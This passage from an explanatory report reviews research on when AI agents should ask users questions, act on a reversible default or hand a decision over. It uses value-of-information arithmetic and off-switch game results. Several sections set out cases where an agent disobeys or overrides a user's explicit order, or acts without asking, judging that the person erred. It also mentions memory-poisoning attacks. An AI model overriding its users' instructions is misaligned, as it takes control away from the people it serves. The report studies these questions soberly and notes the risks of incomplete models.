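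Letting the model express doubt can also help predict disagreement. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, had three legally trained people answer 14 questions about the legal outlook behind each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions. Ten language models answered the same questions, and both the people and the models could choose "unknown or hard to say". Every model chose it more often when the people split two to one than when they agreed, and most often when all three gave different answers.

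### Disagreement among models and between runs

An agent can also collect answers from several runs of one model, or from several models, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that people would disagree.

Repeated runs of one model are a weak sign of how people would divide. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people chose between two actions in each scenario, and each model answered 20 times. The models' choices varied too little, which produced large errors in scenarios where people were divided. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), four models labeled the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times each. The variety in a model's labels correlated at only 0.20 to 0.24 with the variety in people's labels. A small model fine-tuned on human labels reached 0.47.

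Inoshita and colleagues also tried correcting the models' outputs afterwards by fitting a curve that maps how often a model uses each label to how often people do. This reduced the distance between the model and human distributions by 11% to 15% for three models and increased it slightly for the fourth. All four remained much further from the human distribution than the fine-tuned model was.

Comparing different models can work better. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. Thirteen language models and the three researchers sorted the same texts into two categories under the same written rules. If p is the share of models that choose one category, 2p(1 − p) measures their disagreement, from 0 when all agree to 0.5 when they divide evenly. In the studies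 where people agreed more overall, model disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts where the three people were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they split. In the other studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. A value of 0.25 corresponds to about two dissenting models out of 13, so even a small minority of models can be worth noticing.

Nakamura and colleagues recommend leaving out models that agree with people far less than people agree with each other, because the models' disagreement may only reflect poor ability. Small changes to the prompt can also reveal ambiguity. For most models, these changes altered the classification more often on texts that people disagreed about.

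He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement among six models to choose what to ask people about. The models labelled 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, and the researchers scored each remark by

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n,

where p is the share of models choosing a given label, the sum runs over the labels, and n is the number of models. The score reaches 1 only if every model gives a different answer. Six models that divide evenly between "archive" and "delete" score just 0.39, so a designer with two options shouldn't wait for a score near 1.

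A language model then wrote questions about the disputed remarks, and experts' answers went into revised labelling rules. In the best version, models using these rules matched expert labels 60.5% of the time, against 57.8% with rules that experts had refined over six months. That comparison doesn't show whether disputed remarks led to better questions than randomly chosen remarks would have.

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, found no link between disagreement among models and disagreement among people. Seven models scored 1,946 conference calls between company managers and financial analysts on qualities such as sentiment, clarity and political risk. Only 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between calls that appeared across the models' scores. If ambiguous calls caused the rest, analysts and investors should have disagreed more after calls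 on which the models' scores differed more. But the models' disagreement did not predict the spread of analysts' forecasts, trading volume or the variability of share prices.

Explicit rules didn't help either. When the researchers told the models to count specific expressions, such as names and dates, and divide by the length of the text, the models' rankings of the calls had an average correlation of only 0.23. Poor counting presumably caused many of the differences in the rankings.

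The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of the conflict. Nakamura and colleagues compared people and models on the same task, whereas analysts' forecasts depend on much besides the wording of a call. The models in the conference-call study also gave numerical scores, and a third of the variation came from some models scoring consistently higher or lower than others. A designer can avoid that problem by having models choose between the agent's actual options. It is still worth checking that the models disagree more where people do, using a sample of cases that people have judged.

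### Runs that choose different methods

Repeated runs can be more useful when an agent has to choose between defensible methods, because each run leaves a record of its choices. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same data and research question, and the agents chose different measures. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes the same design in more detail. The agents tested six hypotheses about market quality on ten years of trading data for one fund, and their results varied much as those of human research teams do. A single choice of method could account for nearly all of the variation, and agents that made the same choice carried it out in similar ways.

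A designer can find that choice by comparing the runs. For example, if some runs measure trading in dollars and others in shares, and this explains most of the difference in results, the agent can ask the user which measure to use. It doesn't need to ask about the dozens of other choices.

Agents' runs don't cover the full range of human choices. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found that agents capture much of the variation among human researchers. But Menkveld (2026) compared agents with finance research teams and found that some human estimates fell below −100,000%, while the agents produced no such extremes. Menkveld considers this difference benign because it removes a bias from the results. Still, a designer who uses agents' runs to predict the range of human results will probably underestimate it.

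An agent can resolve some variation between runs without asking anyone. In the replication described in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), runs differed by up to about 1,000 respondents because the published study left four choices open, such as how to treat a code for "no answer" in the income data. The original researchers' archived code settled all four. An agent facing choices like these should look for archived code before asking anyone.

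### Opposed camps and wide spread

A wide spread of opinion doesn't always mean that people form opposed camps. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an Opposition Index to measure the camps directly:

index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid).

P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of people who give low, middle and high ratings. The smaller of P_low and P_high limits the index, because opposition needs two sides, and people in the middle reduce it further. The index is 1 if half of the people give low ratings and half give high ratings, and 0 if either group is empty.

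Variance and the index can rank the same cases in opposite orders. In these examples the ratings run from 0 to 4, with 0 and 1 counting as low and 3 and 4 as high:

| Ratings | Variance | Opposition Index |
|---|---|---|
| Half give 1, half give 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One fifth give each rating from 0 to 4 | 2.00 | 0.64 |
| 80% give 0, 20% give 4 | 2.56 | 0.40 |

An agent that asked first where the variance was highest would start with the case in which four people in five agree.

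The index works only if people can answer "no preference". The mostly indifferent population from the previous section, with 20 people who want to archive and 80 who don't care, scores 0 when that answer is available. If everyone has to pick a side, the population divides 60 to 40 and scores 0.8, the same as one with a real 60-to-40 disagreement.

Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to predict disagreement from the text of offensive, hateful and toxic comments. The correlation between predicted and actual variance was about 0.3 to 0.45. The predicted index of opposition separated comments with no opposition from those with some, but comments with a true index near 1 received predictions of only about 0.4. An agent that asked only when the predicted index was above 0.5 would therefore miss most of the highly divisive cases. A designer should set the threshold by checking predictions against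 real splits.

Part of this shortfall may come from the labels, because many comments had only four or five annotators. If 70% of people would rate a comment low and 30% high, four annotators will split two to two about a quarter of the time, giving an observed index of 1 when the true index is 0.6. Zhang and Çöltekin also note that extreme opposition may depend on annotators' politics and experience, information that a model can't get from the comment.

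### From the population to one user

Even with a perfect estimate of the population, the agent has only a 60% chance of guessing this team lead's answer correctly. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports that language models reproduce a group's spread of answers far better than they predict any individual's answer. The agent needs evidence about the team lead to make a better guess.

One approach is to train a model on who gave each answer. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describes models that learn a set of numbers for each annotator from that person's past labels and combine it with the text of a new item, so they can predict different labels from two annotators for the same item. This works for people with past labels in the data, but a new user doesn't have any.

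Zheng and colleagues tested how much a person's written history helps models predict their views, using 110 Supreme Court cases that each had one majority opinion and one dissent. The models had to predict how a particular judge would answer the main legal question without seeing the judge's name. With no information about the judge, they had to give the same answer for both sides, so their accuracy had to be 50%. A profile of the judge's legal outlook, which the models built from earlier opinions, raised accuracy to about 62% on average and 71% for the best model.

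The gain came from the judges who disagreed with the majority. Without a profile, the models gave the majority's answer about 91% of the time, perhaps because they had seen the decisions in training. With a profile, accuracy rose by 31 points for dissenting judges and fell by 8 points for judges in the majority. An agent that relies on a user's history should likewise serve unusual users better but make some more mistakes about typical ones.

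Recent evidence deserves more weight, but older evidence still helps. Profiles that gave recent opinions more weight improved accuracy by 11.9 points, about the same as the 11.7 points from a plain average. Profiles that used only the latest opinion on each topic improved it by 8.8 points.

Users of a new agent may have made only a few choices. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) studied a model that predicts a new person's next choice from their past ones, without retraining. They proved that predictions from yes-or-no choices can stay wrong for some people even with unlimited data. Strong preferences are hard to tell apart from choices alone, because a person picks the favourite 95% of the time when the score gap between two options is 3, and almost always when it is 6. The simple model they analysed can't correct for this for everyone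 at once. Adding response times solves the problem in their theory and improved predictions in their experiments.

Yes-or-no choices may still be useful, since the proof covers only a very simple, single-layer network. Under the same assumptions, ordinary logistic regression can recover a person's preferences from enough varied choices, though an agent rarely has that many.

A stated preference can make up for a short history, and the agent can combine the two by multiplying odds. After the team lead's earlier instruction to empty the recycle bin, the chance of archiving was 33%, or odds of 0.5. The agent might then find a note in which the team lead asked colleagues to keep anything a client might need. If 40% of people who archive would write such a note but only 10% of people who delete would, the odds rise fourfold to 2, and the chance of archiving rises to 67%.

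Multiplying like this is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the agent knows what the person wants. Three folders that the team lead emptied in one afternoon probably reflect a single decision, so the agent should count them as little more than one piece of evidence.

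## Deciding whether a question is worth its cost

Even if an agent knows that people would split 60 to 40 over the team folder, it may have no good reason to ask. Whether it should ask also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how much trouble the question would cause and whether the answer could change what the agent does. In the 1960s, decision theorists combined these considerations in a quantity called the value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing after hearing an answer rather than now, before subtracting the trouble of asking.

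An agent can calculate it in four steps:

1. List what the user might want, and give each possibility w a probability P(w).
2. Let U(a, w) be the value of action a to a user who wants w. The expected value of an action is Σ P(w) U(a, w). Call the highest expected value among the available actions V.
3. For each answer y that the user might give, update the probabilities and find the new highest expected value, V(y).
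4. Average these values over the possible answers, and subtract V:

Value of information = Σ P(y) V(y) − V.

If a question costs c, the agent should ask it when its value of information is greater than c. If there are several candidate questions, the agent should ask the one whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and act once no question's value exceeds its cost.

The value of information can't be negative as long as the agent interprets answers correctly, because it can always do what it would have done without asking. The value is zero if no possible answer would change the action. For example, if an agent would archive the files regardless of the team lead's answer, it gains nothing by asking, however unsure it is of what the answer will be.

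### A simple threshold

The rule becomes very short when there are two options, either mistake costs the same amount L, and the user's answer is always right. Let e be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong. Acting now then costs eL on average and asking first costs c, so the agent should ask when

e > c / L.

If a question takes 2 minutes and a mistake wastes 60, the agent should ask when its best guess has more than a 3.3% chance of being wrong. This is Chow's rule for reading cheques, except that the agent asks a question instead of rejecting the input.

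The threshold depends on three assumptions besides equal costs and reliable answers: the probability e is accurate, the user has no easy way to correct the agent afterwards, and every question costs the same.

### The team folder in minutes

Suppose a question takes 2 minutes of the team lead's time, including getting back to the meeting. The table measures mistakes in minutes of the team lead's time.

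| Split (archive–delete) | Wrongly archiving costs | Wrongly deleting costs | Average cost of archiving now | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 3 | 300 | 1.2 | Archive |
| 60–40 | 60 | 60 | 24 | Ask |
| 97–3 | 300 | 300 | 9 | Ask |

In the first case, the team lead can delete wrongly archived files in 3 minutes but would need five hours to rebuild wrongly deleted ones. Fixing mistakes would take an average of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 minutes if the agent archives and 0.6 × 300 = 180 minutes if it deletes. Even a perfect answer would save only 1.2 minutes compared with archiving, so a 2-minute question isn't worth asking.

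In the second case, archiving is also hard to undo, perhaps because an outside company stores the archive, and either mistake wastes an hour. Archiving is still the better guess, but it now wastes 0.4 × 60 = 24 minutes on average, and asking would save 22 of them.

The third folder may hold personal data that the company has promised to delete, so archiving it wrongly is as serious as deleting it wrongly. Only 3 people in 100 would want it deleted, but the expected loss from archiving it without asking is still 0.03 × 300 = 9 minutes, so the agent should ask.

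An even split is neither necessary nor sufficient for asking, because the agent should act without asking in the first case, where people are closely divided, and ask in the third, where nearly all of them agree.

### When answers are unreliable

So far we have assumed that the team lead always answers correctly. In practice, the team lead may press the wrong button or have a different folder in mind, and people often approve prompts without reading them.

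Suppose answers in the third case are right only 90% of the time, and the agent asks 1,000 team leads. Of the 970 who want the files archived, 97 say "delete" by mistake. Of the 30 who want them deleted, 27 say "delete". Only 27 of the 124 "delete" answers (22%) are right, so the agent should archive the files whatever the answer, and asking just wastes 2 minutes.

A "delete" answer should change the agent's action only if answers are right more than 97% of the time, because only then do genuine requests to delete outnumber mistaken ones. For the question to be worth the 2 minutes, answers must be right more than about 97.7% of the time.

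Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a general version of this condition. They study an agent that remembers its user's preferences and must decide whether a new statement is a real change of mind or text planted by an attacker. Let κ be the cost of a question as a fraction of the cost of one error, and let ε be the probability that the answer is wrong. Asking beats every rule that doesn't ask when κ + ε is below the error rate without asking. In the third case, κ is 2/300, or about 0.7%, and the error rate without asking is 3%, so the condition holds if ε is below about 2.3%.

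In the second case, asking saves time even when answers are much less reliable, as long as they are right more than about 63% of the time. If they are right 90% of the time, asking takes 2 minutes plus an average of 6 for mistakes, compared with 24 for archiving at once. Reliability therefore matters most when the agent is already confident, because the user is then more likely to answer by mistake than to want something unusual.

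### Disagreement is a poor guide to what to ask

*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules for an agent that can ask about only a few of many open points. The first picks the points on which the agent's judgement is most likely to differ from a person's, and the second also takes into account how much each point matters.

They used 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and each selection rule chose a few aspects on which to consult the human reviewers. A statistical model then predicted the paper's average review score from all the AI scores and the chosen human ones. The main rule ranked aspects by

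relevance² × residual variance.

Residual variance is how much human judgements of an aspect vary in ways the AI scores can't predict. Relevance is how strongly that unpredicted part affects the overall score. The formula doesn't include the size of the disagreement between the AI and reviewers. If the AI rates every paper's originality two points too high, it disagrees with reviewers on every paper, but the prediction can account for those two points without anyone's input.

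When choosing two aspects, picking the ones with the largest predicted disagreement gave predictions 0.08 to 0.14 points worse than the main rule, which is a big loss on this task. With GPT-5-mini as the AI, predictions were off by about 0.70 points using the AI scores alone and by 0.48 using all ten human judgements. Asking people about three aspects chosen by the main rule also brought the error down to about 0.48.

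Picking aspects by relevance alone also failed, doing significantly worse than picking them at random in 11 of 18 comparisons, because the AI may already judge a highly relevant aspect well.

The main rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: the evidence for the claims, originality and significance. A fixed list of those three did just as well. If an agent repeats one kind of task, the same few questions may nearly always be worth asking, and the agent may not need to work out which ones to ask each time.

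Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews, so the same reviews supplied both the judgements and the scores to predict. When they predicted other reviewers' scores instead, two aspects still closed 86% to 94% of the gap between using AI scores alone and using everything.

The rule never chose ethics, which fewer than 4% of reviews discussed. A rule that minimises average error will miss a rare concern, even a serious one. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which aspects people must always judge. The third folder is a similar case for an agent. Unless the calculation includes the 300 minutes, 3 people in 100 will look like noise.

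### Letting a language model estimate the value

The team-folder calculation used invented numbers, which a working agent has to estimate. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, get most of them from the language model itself. Their agent works as follows:

1. The model gives a probability for each thing the user might want.
2. It considers a handful of questions with fixed answers, such as yes or no.
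3. For each question, it predicts how a user with each possible wish would answer.
4. It adds each imagined answer to the conversation and estimates the probabilities again.
5. The agent calculates each question's value, subtracts a set cost, and asks the best one if anything is left. Otherwise it acts.

The designer sets the stakes. In one task, the agent identified an animal from a list of 100, and a correct guess was worth 1. In another, it diagnosed one of 15 diseases, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. The other two tasks were recommending a flight after seeing the user's past choices and shopping online from requests with some details removed.

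The animal and disease tasks show how the stakes change the agent's behaviour. In one animal game, the value-of-information agent judged further questions not worth their cost after eight, when the model was 55% confident in "alpaca", the correct answer. A rule that waited for 90% confidence needed 17 questions. In one diagnosis, the model reached 90% confidence in irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, so the confidence rule would have stopped with the wrong answer. The value-of-information agent kept asking and correctly diagnosed constipation.

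Dong and colleagues compared the value-of-information agent with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, were told to ask when they needed to, or asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold. They tried several settings of the alternatives and kept the best, which gave those methods an advantage. By their count, which apparently treats narrow losses as ties, the value-of-information agent matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

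On flights, with GPT-4.1 and a low cost per question, it scored 0.35 and asked 1.5 questions on average. The best alternative scored 0.32 and asked three or four. On shopping with the higher cost, never asking scored slightly higher, with 0.54 to its 0.52.

The method's weakness appears when questions are expensive. These are the scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and disease tasks combined, where the maximum is 20:

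| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

If the agent's estimates were accurate, it would ask only questions worth their cost, so on average it couldn't do worse than by asking nothing. A score of −0.96 means it overestimated the value of its questions. This does little harm when the cost per question is low, but a designer who expects busy users should test the agent at a high cost.

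### When the user can correct the agent

Users often see what an agent has done and tell it to do something else. Guessing about the second folder loses 24 minutes on average, but suppose the team lead will check the folder straight away and can have a mistake reversed in 4 minutes. Guessing then loses an average of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 minutes, which is less time than asking would take.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, an algorithm for deciding whether to ask a clarifying question. When a request is ambiguous, a language model proposes five interpretations and scores each for how well it fits the conversation. It then writes five candidate questions and predicts how a user who meant each interpretation would answer. The agent estimates how good its reply would be after each answer and subtracts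 a penalty for making the user read the question and write an answer.

The agent does a similar calculation for replying at once. If the user is likely to correct a bad reply, the value of replying includes what the agent would learn from the correction, minus the user's effort in writing it. The agent estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight on its most likely interpretation, and asks only if asking has the higher value.

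The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions with simulated users and compared it with a version that asks whichever question reduces uncertainty the most. These are the results with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the highest limits on message length. Correctness runs from 0 to 1.

| | Questions | Corrections | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, no corrections possible | 5.6 | – | 0.553 |
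| Uncertainty version, no corrections possible | 9.1 | – | 0.536 |
| REVOIR, corrections possible | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.562 |
| Uncertainty version, corrections possible | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.556 |

REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions when users could correct it, while the version that only reduces uncertainty asked about as many as before. With the tightest limits on message length, REVOIR's questions also fell by about half, but users made enough corrections that the total of questions and corrections rose from 1.9 to 2.2.

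Correctness differed only slightly. Answering at once scored 0.495, and an agent that already knew the right answer and put it in its own words scored 0.619. A method that generated 20 candidate replies each time and took a majority vote on whether to ask scored 0.564 without corrections, but used more than three times as much text.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often did better by answering immediately than with any method that asked questions. When someone asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions. The scoring didn't penalise long answers, so covering every interpretation helped its score. An agent can do this when the interpretations only call for different information, but not when they call for incompatible actions, such as keeping and deleting the only copy of a file.

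More reasoning didn't lead to better decisions about when to ask. With a standard prompt, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at reasoning settings above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to decide whether another question would help.

The gains were larger on a second test, in which an agent cooked in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. With examples of other users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask good questions satisfied about 44% and asked five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked, by about 6 percentage points, even though REVOIR had to ask all its questions before starting to cook.

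The researchers also made the simulated user inattentive, so that a fifth of questions got a reply such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR didn't account for such replies but still gave the most correct answers when the user couldn't correct it. These replies waste a question but don't mislead the agent, so the test doesn't cover the harder problem in the third folder, where a careless user says "delete" but means "archive".

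### The off-switch game

The value of information also provides a theoretical argument for letting people overrule a machine. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a robot considering an action. The action's value to a human is U, which the human knows and the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0.

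Suppose an agent is considering deleting a folder and estimates a 70% chance that this saves the user 10 minutes and a 30% chance that it wastes 20. Deleting the folder immediately saves 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 minute on average. If the agent waits for approval, a user who knows their own interests allows the deletion only if it saves time, so waiting saves 0.7 × 10 = 7 minutes on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with the same goals as the human never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide, and strictly gains if the action might be good or bad. The gain is the smaller of the expected benefit from the good cases and the expected loss from the bad ones. In the example these are 7 and 6 minutes, so waiting gains 6. The proof works for the same reason that information never has negative value, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether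 U is positive.

The argument gets weaker as the robot becomes more certain or the human less reliable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the point that a robot can't always trust the human to be rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled an imperfect human who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with an added measure of carelessness, β. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

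σ²S − |μ|C.

S measures how sharply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's true value, and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of consulting someone whose choices depend on what is good for them. The second is what the robot would lose if those interventions were random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler's choices are weak evidence of whether the car is doing the right thing.

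Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that making an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants, so that it always defers, makes it less useful. The loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from. Too little uncertainty is also a problem, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct.

The waiting robot is in effect using a permission prompt, which takes none of the user's time in this game. If reading the prompt takes the user 2 minutes, the gain in the example drops from 6 to 4, and a nearly certain agent would do better to act without asking.

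The human also needs to know enough to judge the proposal. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which neither side has the whole picture. A user wants to delete some files and knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent has deletion code that it knows to be either legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

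| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user can't tell whether it has legacy or modern code. Users with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and users with version 2.0 should agree. The average result over the four combinations of version and code is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an agent that shares the user's goals can have a reason to act without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational.

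If the agent says which code it has and then waits, the user can refuse both mismatches and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can tell the user everything it has observed can safely leave every decision to the user. Partial communication never lowers the best achievable result, but it can mean that the agent defers less often under the best policy. Asking without reporting what the agent has found may therefore be worse than not asking.

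### Following the answer

Because people make mistakes, an agent that has asked may do better if it doesn't always do what it is told. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared two robots in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, one that follows every order and one that uses all the orders so far to infer what the human wants. They proved that if the second robot's model of the human is right, it does at least as well on average, and does better unless the human is perfectly rational. It gains by disobeying orders that don't fit the pattern. For example, a car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

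This holds only if the agent's model of the person's preferences is right. Suppose an agent's model of the team lead covers only the age and size of files, and the team lead keeps refusing to delete old, large files because they contain contracts. No preference about age and size explains these refusals, so the agent may treat them as mistakes. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out things the human cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant things erred towards obedience, but still did better than the robot that simply followed orders.

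Milli and colleagues also propose a test for whether a robot's model is incomplete. The robot follows the first ten orders regardless of its own judgement, and checks whether some set of preferences could explain each order on its own. If it often can't find an explanation, its model probably leaves something out, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test improved the results of robots with incomplete models and did no harm to the others. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err towards obedience in the meantime.

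This complicates the advice about the third folder. If answers are right 90% of the time, then by the arithmetic the agent should archive the files even after the team lead has said "delete". But the agent's 97% and 90% are estimates from a model that may leave something out. A user who sees the agent ignore a clear answer also has good reason to stop trusting it. An agent that wouldn't follow a "delete" answer shouldn't ask. If it has already asked, it can check the answer before doing anything permanent.

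### Costs that nobody knows

Nobody has measured how much losing a folder harms a team lead. Dong and colleagues simply set the value of a diagnosis at ten times that of an animal guess, and REVOIR's users state how many words they are willing to read and write, but an agent in an office has neither an assigned value nor a stated limit.

Deciding whether to ask may not require a precise estimate of how much time a mistake would lose. For a 60–40 split where either mistake would lose the same amount of time, a 2-minute question is worth asking if a mistake would lose more than 2/0.4 = 5 minutes. For a 97–3 split, the threshold is 2/0.03, or about 67 minutes. A designer who can't say whether losing a folder would set the user back one hour or ten can still be sure that it would be more than 5 minutes. When the plausible losses fall on both sides of the break-even point, the expected gain or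 loss from asking is often small, unless one of the plausible losses is very high.

Deciding whose time to count is harder. The table includes only the team lead's time, but colleagues may depend on the files too. If ten of them would each lose half an hour, wrongly deleting the folder would waste 300 more minutes than the team lead might think. The team lead may also overlook this when answering, so the agent could mention in its question that other people use the files.

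### Estimates that are wrong

If the agent puts 99.5% on archiving the third folder when the true figure is 97%, it estimates the expected loss from acting at 0.005 × 300 = 1.5 minutes and doesn't ask, though the true expected loss is 9 minutes. The opposite error is less harmful, because a needless question wastes at most 2 minutes as long as the answer is reliable. When a mistake would do much more harm than a needless question, the agent should lean towards asking if it doubts its own probabilities.

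An agent should often doubt its own probability estimates. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the model's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for diseases, where the stakes were higher. Stated confidence is also a weak guide over long runs. Lin and colleagues point out that even an accurate estimate of the chance of failure wouldn't be enough, because the agent also needs to know whether stepping in now would change the outcome, which they call the intervention advantage. If a run will probably fail because a website is down, for example, the agent has no reason to question its user.

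When an agent picks the question with the highest estimated value, it tends to overestimate that value. Suppose five candidate questions are each worth 1 minute, and the agent's estimates typically miss by about a minute in either direction. The highest of the five estimates will average about 2.2 minutes, so the agent will often ask a question that takes 2 minutes but is worth only 1. This may partly explain why Dong and colleagues' agent asked too much when questions were expensive. A designer can reduce the effect by having the agent make a second, independent estimate of the top question's value before asking it.

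### Counting questions one at a time

Both value-of-information agents look only one question ahead, so they can miss questions that are worth asking only in combination. In the third folder, a single question is worth nothing if answers are right 90% of the time. Suppose instead that the agent asks the team lead to confirm any "delete" answer, and deletes only if the second answer is also "delete". If the two answers are wrong independently of each other, the agent makes the wrong choice about 1.5% of the time, which loses 4.6 minutes on average. The questions add another 2.2 minutes, because most team leads are asked only once. The total of about 6.9 minutes is better than the 9 minutes for archiving without asking. The plan fails if both answers rest on the same false belief, for example if the team lead thinks the drive keeps deleted files for a month.

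An agent can also ask too little by treating similar decisions separately. An answer about the first folder was worth only 1.2 minutes. If the team lead has 20 such folders and wants the same thing for all of them, one answer is worth 24 minutes, so the agent should ask once about the whole set.

The opposite mistake is to ask many small questions that each seem worthwhile. Suppose an agent faces 40 unrelated decisions in a day, and an answer to each would be worth 3 minutes. If each question imposes a burden of 2 minutes, asking every time appears to gain 40 minutes. But if each question is slightly more annoying than the last, and the burden rises by 0.1 minutes each time, the total burden is 158 minutes and the answers are worth only 120. The agent should stop after about ten. If the user also starts answering carelessly, the later answers are worth less than 3 minutes and the loss is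 greater.

Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question, and acknowledge that this simplifies how people experience interruptions. Hossain and colleagues instead limit their agent to asking a clarifying question on at most about one turn in twelve. Their agent asks when it is most uncertain about what to do, so it can reach the limit by asking about decisions that hardly matter. A designer can avoid this by raising the cost c in the agent's calculation until the number of questions fits the limit, so that the agent asks only the most valuable ones.

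## Choosing between a question, a set of options, a reversible default and a handover

An agent that has decided not to act silently still has to choose how to involve somebody. Asking about the team folder takes 2 minutes of the team lead's time, while a one-line message that the files are now in the archive takes perhaps 20 seconds to read and doesn't delay the work.

### What speaks for each form

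A single question works well when the split depends on one fact about the user and the agent can't do much without it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of someone who wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband. The assistant should ask about the tone and any shared memories, because a generic card wouldn't be much use.

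A list of options is better when there are several plausible answers. Suppose the agent puts 45% on archiving everything, 35% on deleting everything, 15% on deleting duplicates and archiving the rest, and 5% on leaving the folder alone. Asking about these one at a time, most likely first, would take an average of 1.75 yes-or-no questions. A list needs only one exchange, and the team lead may learn something new from it, such as that the agent can find duplicates. But a list takes longer to read, and the agent can sway the choice by naming a favourite.

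If the user wants information, the agent can often cover several readings of the request in one answer. A request for the roster of "the Giants" could mean a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Tokyo, and OpenAI accepts either a question or an answer that covers all three. For a request about popular colleges in "Rochester", OpenAI prefers that the agent guess the city in New York and offer to switch. If the user wants something made, the agent can also cover several readings, for instance by drawing a chart in two ways and letting the user keep one.

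A reversible default suits the ordinary team folder, where the team lead can delete wrongly archived files in 3 minutes. Archiving and reporting takes about 1.5 minutes of the team lead's time, 20 seconds to read the report and an average of 1.2 minutes to fix mistakes, while a question takes 2 minutes. The default is reversible only if the team lead reads the report while the action can still be undone. If the archive erases its contents after 30 days, a team lead who reads the report after five weeks can't restore the files. OpenAI also prefers actions that the assistant can reverse by itself to those that would need work from the user.

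Handing over a decision makes sense when someone else has knowledge or authority the user lacks. Mirsky and colleagues warn that escalation fails if the person who receives the problem lacks the context, time or expertise to deal with it. They add that an agent has to allow for slow replies and for actions already under way. An administrator who gets the message "Please advise on team folder" on a Friday evening can't do much with it. The agent should pass on what it has found, what it has done and when it needs an answer, and have a safe plan in case no answer comes.

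An agent is right to decline when every action it could take might do serious harm and it can't reach anyone with authority. But declining isn't always the cautious choice. If a company has promised to erase personal data by Friday, an agent that leaves the data in place past the deadline makes the company break its promise.

The agent can also combine these forms. While it waits for an answer about the folder, it can make a list of the duplicates, since most of the options will require one. OpenAI recommends asking and doing preliminary work at the same time where possible, which makes a slow reply less of a problem.

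### Choosing which options to show

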